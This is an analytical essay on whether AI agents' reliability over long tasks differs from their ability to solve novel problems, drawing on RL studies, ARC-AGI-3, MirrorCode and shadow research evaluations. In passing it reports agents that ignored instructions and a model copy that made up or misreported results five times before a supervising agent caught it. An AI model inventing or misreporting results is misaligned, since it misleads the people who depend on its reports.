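advantage = (mark − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

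If two of eight attempts are correct, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight fail, every mark equals the average, so the model learns nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this happens on exactly the problems the model can't yet solve.

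There is therefore reason to expect this training to improve reliability without adding new solutions, and Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly that in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared trained models with their base models. In mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six problem sets, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME competition. They also tested programming and questions about images.

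The trained models did better than the base models on a single attempt. But when each model had k attempts and needed only one success (pass@k), the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the practice problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

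Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable school problems and found at least one valid argument for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess rarely passes every test.

Both scores come from the same short problems, one measured with a single attempt and the other with many. Although one ability appears to improve while another stands still, the experiment doesn't compare long routine work with novel problems.

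Pass@256 also hides large improvements. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises the 1% to 50% can add only eight points to that score. With three attempts, the chance of success would rise from 3% to 88%, and a user might reasonably say that the model had learned to solve the problem. Epoch's extra runs on most of the Erdős conjectures allowed two to five attempts, so improvements of this kind could matter a great deal there.

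### Does the range of solvable problems really stand still?

Later results are mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised its success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts (pass@64) from 66.7% to 63.3%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a much smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, on school arithmetic. Its success rate rose from 58.0% to 61.3% on one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% within 256. They still conclude that training only taught the model to try its best existing reasoning first. That is plausible for the 94.5% of problems it could already solve within 256 attempts, but harder to say of the rest, since the share it failed on every attempt fell from 5.5% to 3.1%.

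*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the falling scores. A model that solves a problem once in eight practice attempts probably has a success rate near one in eight, and at that rate 256 attempts are practically certain to include a success. Most ordinary training is on problems like this, where further practice can't raise pass@256 but does narrow the range of approaches the model tries, which can make it lose solutions to other problems.

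Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of practice problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, single-attempt success on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their method scores each failure −1 instead of comparing it with a group average, so the model can learn what to avoid even when all eight attempts fail. Even ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number.

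This is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. It doesn't prove that the model gained new ideas, because some of the "unsolved" practice problems were probably ones it could already solve occasionally. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail eight attempts in a row 92% of the time.

Cai and colleagues got a larger effect by adding solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, showed it the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Across five model settings, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Because a teacher was involved, this is a poor counterexample to Yue and colleagues, who had found that copying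 a stronger model's reasoning widens the range of problems a model can solve.

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's pass@32 when it came straight after general training, but not when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the practice questions. But 32 attempts is few, and the base models in the earlier experiments often needed more than that to catch up.

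Whether the range of problems a model can solve widens seems to depend mostly on which problems it practises and what it can learn from when it fails. It also depends on why the unsolved problems are hard. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice at easy steps can make long problems solvable, because the chances of getting each step right multiply. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so it would usually fail even with 256 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds on 36% of single attempts. The model can now solve the problem only because it has become more reliable at steps it already knew.

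Greater reliability produces the new solution in this case, which makes the two capabilities hard to separate cleanly. But more reliability would not help with a problem where one step needs an idea that the model never generates.

### Learning to recover from mistakes

Agents give a more relevant test because they act, see the result and act again. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on four kinds of task. These included programming, with up to ten turns, and FrozenLake, with up to 70 turns, a game of crossing an icy grid without falling into a hole.

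Training made the agents better at finishing tasks but no better at choosing the next step. In the same position, the trained version of the 4-billion-parameter model made a better move than the untrained one only 46.8% of the time in programming and 42.8% in the game. When a mistake was planted just before the decision, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Starting from the same mistakes, the trained agent completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained one.

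Training raised the share of mistakes that the agent repaired, but its accuracy per step stayed about the same or fell slightly. This is some of the best evidence that recovering from mistakes, which multi-day work requires, is a partly separate skill.

The decline in single steps may have a simpler cause. An agent with ten turns loses little by submitting a rough program, reading the test failures and fixing them, so training may teach it to be careless early on. Zhu and colleagues tried varying the number of turns allowed during training, and told the agent how many it had left. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model completed at least once in eight attempts:

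| Training | Programming, quarter of the turns | Programming, all turns | FrozenLake, quarter of the turns | FrozenLake, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 61.6 |
| Always with the full number of turns | 29.2 | 59.0 | 28.7 | 72.4 |
| With varied numbers of turns | 38.1 | 61.2 | 37.6 | 73.5 |

With varied limits, the agent kept its gains on long runs and also did better on short ones, and most of the drop in single-step quality disappeared. The training conditions therefore caused at least part of the trade-off. The experiment separates recovery from careful choice of each step, but it doesn't test the ability to solve novel problems, which is different from single-step quality.

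Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether training on one kind of problem affects performance on another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search for facts, then tested it on questions where the second search depends on the first, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, it could answer 81 of 100, up from 77 before training. On competition mathematics without tools, it solved 84 problems both before and after training, gaining three and losing three.

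At face value, practice at dependent steps improved performance on dependent steps but not on mathematics. However, the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. On the search test, the model gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Another version of the model, trained to copy expert searches and also shown no mathematics, went from solving 84 math problems to 89. The search test also required only two searches in a row, which is much shorter than multi-day work.

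### From easy chains to harder mathematics

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) provides a more striking case of transfer. It joins easy problems into long ones, so that each answer feeds into the next question, and a checker marks only the final answer. In the paper's example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times as much. She has half the money, and gets $15 from her parents and twice that from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year.

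They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B Instruct, on single problems, then on pairs, and so on up to chains of five. For comparison, they gave another copy the same amount of training on single problems alone. The results, in percentages correct, included these:

| Test | Before training | After single problems | After chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One school problem | 82.8 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| Chain of two | 35.1 | 37.1 | 58.5 |
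| Chain of three | 20.1 | 21.4 | 36.4 |
| Chain of five | 3.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 |

The two training methods left the model about equally good at single problems and far apart on chains. Motwani and colleagues express this by adding a term to the usual multiplication. For a chain of two,

success = p × p × σ

where p is accuracy on one problem and σ is the chance of carrying the first result correctly into the second. If errors were independent and nothing else went wrong, σ would be 1. By this formula it was about 0.51 before training, 0.49 after practice on single problems and 0.79 after practice on chains. Something that matters for long problems improved while accuracy on short ones hardly differed, which is the kind of result that the two-capability view needs.

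Because of how they estimated p, σ may partly measure ordinary difficulty. Joining problems changes the numbers in them, and working out how many pages James writes may be harder for a model when the letter has 1,000 pages than when it has three, particularly if the original question was in its training data.

The same model then took tests that it hadn't trained for. A separate comparison used standard reinforcement learning on the same source of school problems:

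| Test | Before training | After standard training | After chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 64.2 | 66.2 | 69.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Propositional logic | 22.9 | 12.4 | 47.1 |

Training a model to stay on track through chains of easy arithmetic problems made it better at harder mathematics, which favours a shared ability. The headline result is a doubled score on AIME 2024, but the model still solved only about three of the 30 questions on an average attempt, up from about one and a half. On AIME 2025, training on chains had almost no advantage over standard training, and scores on geometry puzzles fell slightly. The model improved much more in logic.

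It is less clear that the model got better at solving novel problems. Competition problems are hard partly because they have many steps, which is why Motwani and colleagues chose them. A model that loses track less often will finish more of them even if its ideas are no better, and this could explain the entire gain.

Transfer in the other direction seems to depend on length too. Practice on single problems barely improved performance on chains here, whereas the thinking models that Sinha and colleagues tested, which developers had trained to write long solutions, were much better at keeping a running total. Practice at long reasoning may therefore carry over, whatever the reasoning is about. None of these experiments trained a model on days of office work and then tested it on an open problem, so they only suggest what would happen.

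### A novelty test that depended on memory

Changing the harness doesn't change the model, so any improvement can't come from new training. The largest improvement of this kind was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid. Nobody tells the agent the rules, the goal or what the controls do. It has to experiment to work out how the game behaves, then plan a way through, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The games are meant to require no special knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

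ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context-management features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations.

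The scores at different settings for how much the model reasons show how much this mattered:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

One reading is that Astra could solve the games all along but kept losing what it had learned. The adapter gives no hints, rules or extra tools, so the agent had to learn everything it knew about a game by playing. On games the agent solved with both harnesses at the same setting, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, as one would expect if the agent no longer had to work things out again. People taking the test keep their memories between moves, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with them in that respect.

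OpenAI had reported something similar for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), though this is a company's account of its own product. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With that harness, the model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model scored 38.3%.

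The other reading is that the adapter handled some of what makes long work hard, even though it didn't supply solutions to the puzzles. Deciding what to remember is part of learning an unfamiliar game, and the Standard harness deliberately leaves that to the model. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should manage under those conditions.

The first reading explains more of the jump, but the model also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's own test with the Standard harness, so going from Sol to Astra added about 55 points without the adapter. Some of that gain probably came from better notes, since ARC Prize describes Astra inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans. A stronger model can evidently do some of what the harness does.

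It's also unclear which of the adapter's two features helped more, because ARC Prize changed both together. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra presumably had little private reasoning to preserve, yet it scored 96.7%. Either the treatment of long histories accounts for most of the gain or that setting doesn't switch off all reasoning. OpenAI added the features to Sol one after the other and reports that each helped, but it gives a score only for the two combined.

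In a third set-up, the harness also let Astra run code, and Astra wrote software for particular games, including a maze solver and a program that modelled moving guards. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools combined. Strands Agents claims that its harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's claim about its own product, and a harness designed for these games could give the model a lot of help.

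ARC-AGI-3 was meant to measure how well agents cope with novelty, but much of Astra's shortfall came from failing to retain information over a long run. This supports the hypothesis that reliability on long tasks and novel problem-solving are one capability under different conditions. It also means that a low score on a long novelty test may be weak evidence of trouble with novelty. The finding may not extend to office work, where an agent rarely gets such quick and consistent feedback on its actions. Changing the harness barely affected the average score on ShellBench, where tasks take minutes.

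### One model to advise and another to execute

If finding a method and carrying it out are separate abilities, developers might do well to give them to different models, as some already do. Osmani's *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes Anthropic's developer account recommending that a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, do the work and call on Fable 5 for guidance. The stated reason is cost, since most of the tokens are then billed at the lower rate.

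Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a similar division at Cursor, which makes a coding agent. Nate Schmidt, who evaluates models there, says his team uses lighter models for routine work and Fable 5 for the hardest problems, and that no set-up has worked better for them. He says you might not need Fable if you know the path from A to B. The piece is a customer story on a company website and gives no measurements of the combination.

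Even if pairing a cheap model with a strong one measurably succeeded, that might not show that there are two capabilities. Suppose a job has five hard decisions and 200 routine steps. The strong model gets each hard decision right 90% of the time and the cheap one 50%, while both get each routine step right 99.9% of the time. The cheap model would finish the job 2.6% of the time, and the strong model 48%. A pair that passes every hard decision to the strong model and leaves the routine steps to the cheap one would also finish 48% of the time, at a lower price than the strong model alone. This works because the routine steps are easy enough for both models, as we would expect if there were one ability and tasks varied in difficulty.

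The pair would have to beat the strong model working alone. For example, if the cheap model got 99.99% of the routine steps right, the pair would finish 58% of jobs, and the cheap model would be better than the strong one at routine work despite being worse at hard decisions.

Schmidt's favourite test points the other way. He asked models to build a rocket in a space-flight simulator and land it on the moon. Claude Opus ran for more than twelve hours, repeatedly adding fuel until the rocket was too heavy to leave the atmosphere. Fable 5 first flew a mission into orbit to collect data, and landed on the moon within a couple of hours. Schmidt saves Fable 5 for hard problems, and it was also better at this long run, though this is a single anecdote about two models.

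Dividing the work also creates a new way to fail, because the cheap model has to recognise which decisions are hard. If it recognises only half of them and guesses at the rest, the average success rate on hard decisions is 70%, and the pair finishes about 14% of jobs. Recognising when to ask for help may be the scarcest skill in this arrangement, and agents are poor at judging when they have gone wrong.

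## How do agents fare on days-long projects when the goal is specified, and when it is not?

Most of the experiments on training and harnesses used tasks that take minutes or hours, but agents have also spent days on single projects. Some of these projects had an exact goal, and others began with an open question. In mid-2026, agents did much better on those with an exact goal, which suggests that length alone does not defeat them. However, the two kinds of project also gave agents very different ways to check their work.

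### Rebuilding a program without its source code

In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI launched with METR in June 2026, agents have to rebuild whole programs from scratch. The agent can run the original program and see what it prints. It gets the documentation and some example tests, but no access to the source code or the internet. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters for programming languages.

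Each program comes with hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent can run the visible ones while it works, but an average of 34% stay hidden. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's exactly on every test.

One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human help and used $2,600 of computing. That run shows that an agent can keep working for weeks, but it doesn't by itself show that the work was good.

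The agents' best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a rarely used command for handling dates. Epoch describes this as near-perfect but scores it as a failure, the same as a program that never runs. MirrorCode scores can therefore make agents look less reliable than they are.

The hidden tests are the most informative part. If gotree's tests were split like the average program's, about 680 of them were hidden. If those tests were independent, a program would need a 99.9% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing all 680. They aren't independent, since one bug can break many of them, and they probably resemble the visible tests. Still, after work that would take a person weeks, very few errors were left in the parts that the agent couldn't check directly. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents can't keep track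 of many constraints.

The best overall score was 56% in July, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.7 and reports that every model failed on the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate from Epoch and METR that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. The 56% is out of date because it predates GPT-6 Astra. Epoch's leaderboard now leaves out the small programs and allows up to seven days per attempt, so newer scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

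Agents may fail on the largest programs because of their length or because of their difficulty, since a larger program is also more likely to contain a difficult algorithm. Length and difficulty also increase together in METR's suite.

The models had also probably seen much of the original code during training, because most of the programs are open source. Epoch screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation can't explain most of the results, although Epoch doesn't rule out that it helped.

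Rebuilding a program is close to routine work because the goal is fixed and the methods are those of ordinary programming. But the agent still has to design the program's structure and work out by experiment what the original does. If anything, that makes the success stronger evidence about long work.

### When the tests miss something

The specification is less complete when agents port scientific software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight such projects, mostly in biology. In one, agents rebuilt STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that finds where in a genome a fragment of genetic code came from. The new version matched the original's results for more than 99.8% of 10,000 yeast fragments. That may well be good enough for research, but it would count as a failure in MirrorCode.

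Agents also rewrote bayesm, a statistics package. The new version ran two to twenty times faster than the old one, but the first versions of two advanced methods contained errors that were hard to see in the output. In one, the agent had used 1/x instead of x for a control parameter. Earlier tests missed a second bug, which researchers found only when they ran the program on thousands of artificial datasets with known answers.

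Philip Ewels, who led another of the rewrites, called agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss." He never let them judge the accuracy of their own work, and built a separate set of tests instead. In all eight projects, people chose the goals and decided how to check the results, while agents did the programming.

These accounts come from people who took part in the projects, and the report doesn't claim that the eight are typical. They suggest that the agents' reliability depended on how much of the goal someone had turned into a test. The same seems true of smaller jobs. The Decoder mentions a METR study in which software maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that a popular benchmark marked as correct.

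The ports also give a little evidence about whether the model or the harness matters more. An attempt to port MHCflurry, an immunology program, failed in early 2025, and a later one succeeded. The developer, Sergey Feldman, attributes the earlier failure to the models of the time rather than the coding tools around them.

### Six days on an open question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no such specification. Two teams with papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public each wrote down one of their research questions without hinting at the answer. An agent then had six days to write a paper on the question, and an author of the original paper reviewed the result. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Because the findings were unpublished, the agent couldn't look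 them up or recall them from training.

The first question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The second was how to build an alarm for AI models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The alarm had to go off when changes in the data made the predictions less accurate, and stay silent when they didn't.

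The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments on GPUs, and full access to the web and a computer. Each agent could delegate work to other copies of the model and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the crashes to a missing directory. The only technical obstacle the agents couldn't get past was a bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers fixed. Nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

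The research went badly. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personality scored 2 and the paper on the alarm scored 1. The reviewers found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to those the reviewers themselves had started with, but the problems came after that stage.

The agent studying personality had planned about 42 hours of exploration to compare three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first, which had given some positive results. The agent working on the alarm tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small experiments with artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such alarm could make good use of the model's inner workings. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

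The agents used AI reviewers as an internal check, but the reviewers never accepted a draft. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, which made the papers more honest but no more interesting.

### Which failures were failures of reliability?

Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the agents failed. Some concern judgment about research, and others are the sort of thing that would get an office worker into trouble:

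| Failure | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what good research requires | Drawing large conclusions from small, hand-picked datasets | Judgment |
| Not solving problems creatively | Answering serious criticism with caveats | Judgment |
| Not backtracking | Staying with a weak approach with over 100 hours left | Some of each |
| Misusing time and money | Finishing with more than half of the $3,000 unspent | Reliability |
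| Ignoring instructions | Both papers running past the nine-page limit | Reliability |

Backtracking is the hardest to classify. An agent doesn't need a new idea to notice that its approach isn't working, so in that respect backtracking is a matter of reliability. But these agents gave up their most ambitious ideas too quickly, after weak tests, and then held on to their least ambitious ones for too long. To do better, they would have needed the research judgment to tell a bad idea from a good idea that had been badly tested.

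The agents did have reliability failures. They acknowledged the rules about exploration early on and later ignored them. Each agent had one paid credit for the best outside reviewing tool, and one of the two never used its credit. Both papers would have been rejected for their length before anyone at the conference read them.

Yet an agent that followed the instructions would probably have produced a nine-page paper with the same weaknesses. The reviewers objected mainly to the choice of data, the experimental design and the reasoning, and following the instructions would have resolved few of their objections. Poor judgment was therefore the main obstacle on these two projects. Money and time are a partial exception, because a researcher with half the budget left could have run the larger experiments that the papers lacked. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the agents would have used more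 time well, but they didn't test this.

The agents were careful in some respects throughout the six days. On five occasions a copy of the model made up or misreported a result, and each time the agent in charge caught the mistake before it reached the final draft. When a late experiment seemed to overturn one paper's main finding, the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make their papers look better. The agents could revise a particular number when the evidence went against it, but they didn't reconsider the direction of the whole project.

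The harness may explain some of the forgotten instructions. The bug in OpenClaw forced the session to restart 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the restarts made little difference because the two papers were about equally bad, but two runs on different questions are weak evidence for this.

A third run helps show how much the harness mattered. The researchers gave the question about the alarm to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, which rereads the instructions on every turn. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and it contributed nothing new. Lost instructions therefore can't explain the failures of judgment. The agent also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100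 hours unused.

These results call for caution, partly because there were only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already worked on the same questions themselves, so they may have judged the papers more harshly than a stranger would. The original teams had spent months on their papers, and even good researchers often have papers rejected by conferences like this one. The agents also had to submit something, which may have pushed one of them into writing up a negative result. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary of the study published in *AI as Normal Technology*, the project's leaders acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on whether AI will soon improve itself, and that this could have influenced their methods. They have published the reviews and most of the records so that others can check. The verdicts were also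 so clear that a mild bias seems unlikely to have changed them.

### Half of OpenAI's short research tasks

OpenAI has much more data on research tasks, though these are shorter. *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents, working without human intervention, now complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

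Agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not as often as they would if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. If the longer tasks take twice as long as the shorter ones, an agent that completes 46% of the shorter tasks should complete about 21% of the longer ones (0.46²) at constant risk. The actual figure was 35%, which is consistent with METR's data, where the risk falls as a task goes on.

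The type of work matters more than its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of the figures in the table below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same publication, gives others. The categories vary in breadth and may overlap.

| Type of work | Completed without intervention |
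|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing software that runs finished models for users | 25% |

Length can't easily explain this spread. Agents did 11 percentage points worse on the longer group of tasks than on the shorter one, but 54 points worse on the software at the bottom of the table than on monitoring. If each doubling of length lowered results by 11 points, that software would have to take about 30 times as long to write as a training run takes to monitor to account for the gap. These lengths are measured in human working time, so days spent waiting for a run to finish don't count.

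Novelty doesn't explain the differences in success rates either. Launching a training run is about as familiar a job at OpenAI as monitoring one, yet agents succeeded at it less than half as often. They did worst on software for running finished models, which mostly relies on known methods. Analysis presumably requires more interpretation than launching runs or working on that software, yet agents completed more than half of it.

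Even the availability of a checker doesn't fully explain the results, because engineers can test this kind of software for speed and correct output more easily than they can test an analysis. One possible explanation is how much an agent has to get right at once. A person watching a training run can report that something looks odd and leave the decision to somebody else, but to launch a run, they have to get every setting right in a system that only the company uses. New code has to fit in with a lot of existing code and with its maintainers' unwritten preferences. If this guess is right, the hard tasks resemble the errands that agents fail in ShellBench.

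All these figures are OpenAI's estimates of its own products. The company also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures would understate the improvement if researchers now delegate harder work, and overstate it if they have learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly. Their choice of tasks could also affect the table, since they might delegate only the easiest analysis but nearly all of the monitoring.

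In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long a task AI can handle. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of roughly three hours or less in October, while METR had put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, at about 12 hours. METR's tidier tasks probably account for much of the gap. But the two measures also aren't quite the same, because OpenAI counts a task as a failure if a person had to step in at all, and its figures cover whatever researchers chose to delegate.

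Agents seem to do less of the work that needs the most judgment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier set of OpenAI's figures, reports that agents rarely did high-level planning. According to TechRadar, they still have trouble with research judgment and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. This agrees with the shadow evaluations, and it comes from OpenAI, which has no obvious reason to play down what its agents can do.

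### What else differs between the projects

Set side by side, the long projects suggest that agents can manage days of work towards a fixed goal but not days of work on an open question. That is almost the reverse of the popular view that AI solves novel problems and stumbles on routine ones. But the projects differ in more than novelty:

| | Rebuilding gotree | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
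| Model | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Human time | 2 to 17 weeks, by Epoch's estimate | Months, for the whole of each original paper |
| Example of a correct result | The original program | None |
| Feedback during the work | Tests with exact answers | Opinions from AI reviewers |
| Seen in training | Probably | No |
| Standard | Matching an existing program | Acceptance by a leading conference |

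Kirgis and colleagues had earlier used OpenClaw with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to build an iPhone app, and the agent finished and released it on its own. This is a closer comparison than gotree because the same group ran both experiments with similar software. The newer model did worse, so the change of model doesn't explain the difference in results, and the harness probably doesn't either.

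Feedback is a more serious rival to novelty as an explanation. Kirgis and colleagues list several AI research projects in which agents did well when they had a number to improve. In one, they beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. In another, they found better ways to train a strong model with guidance from a weaker one, and outdid the human researchers in a limited comparison. Research itself is therefore not what makes agents fail. But a question already reduced to a single number may also need fewer new ideas, so these successes don't fully separate the effect of feedback from that of novelty.

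The agents in the shadow evaluations also got plenty of criticism, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human ones. For instance, the human reviewer thought the personality traits in one paper looked hand-picked, and the agent's own reviewer had already called them "hand-picked". But this feedback was harder to act on than MirrorCode's. A failed test in MirrorCode shows which output is wrong and what it should have been, whereas an agent told that its traits are hand-picked still has to think of a better way to choose them. The AI reviewers also listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, so the agent had to decide which mattered.

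These reviewers correctly rejected every draft, but they might have rejected a good paper too, so it isn't clear how good they were. An agent that always gets the same verdict can't use it to tell whether a change has helped.

Two experiments would help separate the effect of novelty from that of feedback quality. In the first, agents would rebuild gotree using only the documentation and the original program, without being able to run the tests. If they did much worse, their reliability in MirrorCode depended heavily on the tests. In the second, agents would try again to design the alarm, with a program that measured how well each version worked on data they had never seen. If they succeeded, the lack of good feedback would have been the main obstacle, and the two kinds of project would require more similar abilities than the results so far suggest.

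### Discovering hidden rules

*UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) varied length and novelty in a more controlled setting. In one of its three environments, the agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid with some squares marked with the letters A to E. Each letter changes the agent's score or energy according to a hidden rule. For example, one letter adds two points if the total number of steps so far is divisible by three, and otherwise subtracts one. The agent can take notes, run code and restart on a new grid. When it finishes exploring, it must state every rule.

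This is novel work, because nobody tells the agent the rules and it couldn't have learned them in advance. It also becomes longer with every rule that the researchers add. To find out which matters more, they gave GLM-4.5, an open model from 2025, between one and five hidden rules and as much exploration as it wanted. The score is the percentage of the rules it identified. The number of rules it found on average, and its tool calls per rule, follow from the published figures:

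| Hidden rules | Score | Rules found | Tool calls | Tool calls per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.4% | 0.34 | 46 | 46 |
| 2 | 14.1% | 0.28 | 70 | 35 |
| 3 | 9.4% | 0.28 | 84 | 28 |
| 4 | 7.0% | 0.28 | 87 | 22 |
| 5 | 5.6% | 0.28 | 88 | 18 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the agent mainly struggles to sustain its reasoning over a long task, rather than to work out individual rules. The table only partly supports this. If the agent had investigated each rule as thoroughly as it did when there was only one, its score should have stayed at about 34%, so something did go wrong as the task grew. But it found about 0.3 rules on average whether there were two or five, and it made fewer tool calls per rule as the number of rules increased. An agent that stops exploring too soon would produce the same figures as one that loses track of what it has learned.

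The first row also casts some doubt on their conclusion. With a single rule and no limit on exploration, the agent still failed about two times in three, so the novel part of the work was hard for this model even in the shortest version of the task. Adding rules lengthens the task, but it also makes the agent work out which letter caused which change in its score.

Longer exploration didn't reliably help the agent. With all five rules, GLM-4.5 scored highest when it could take up to 125 steps and slightly lower at 150. It did better when the harness cleared its history before the context window filled up and told it to read its own notes. This suggests that how the agent handled information mattered, at least in the longer runs. The harness's much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3 suggests the same.

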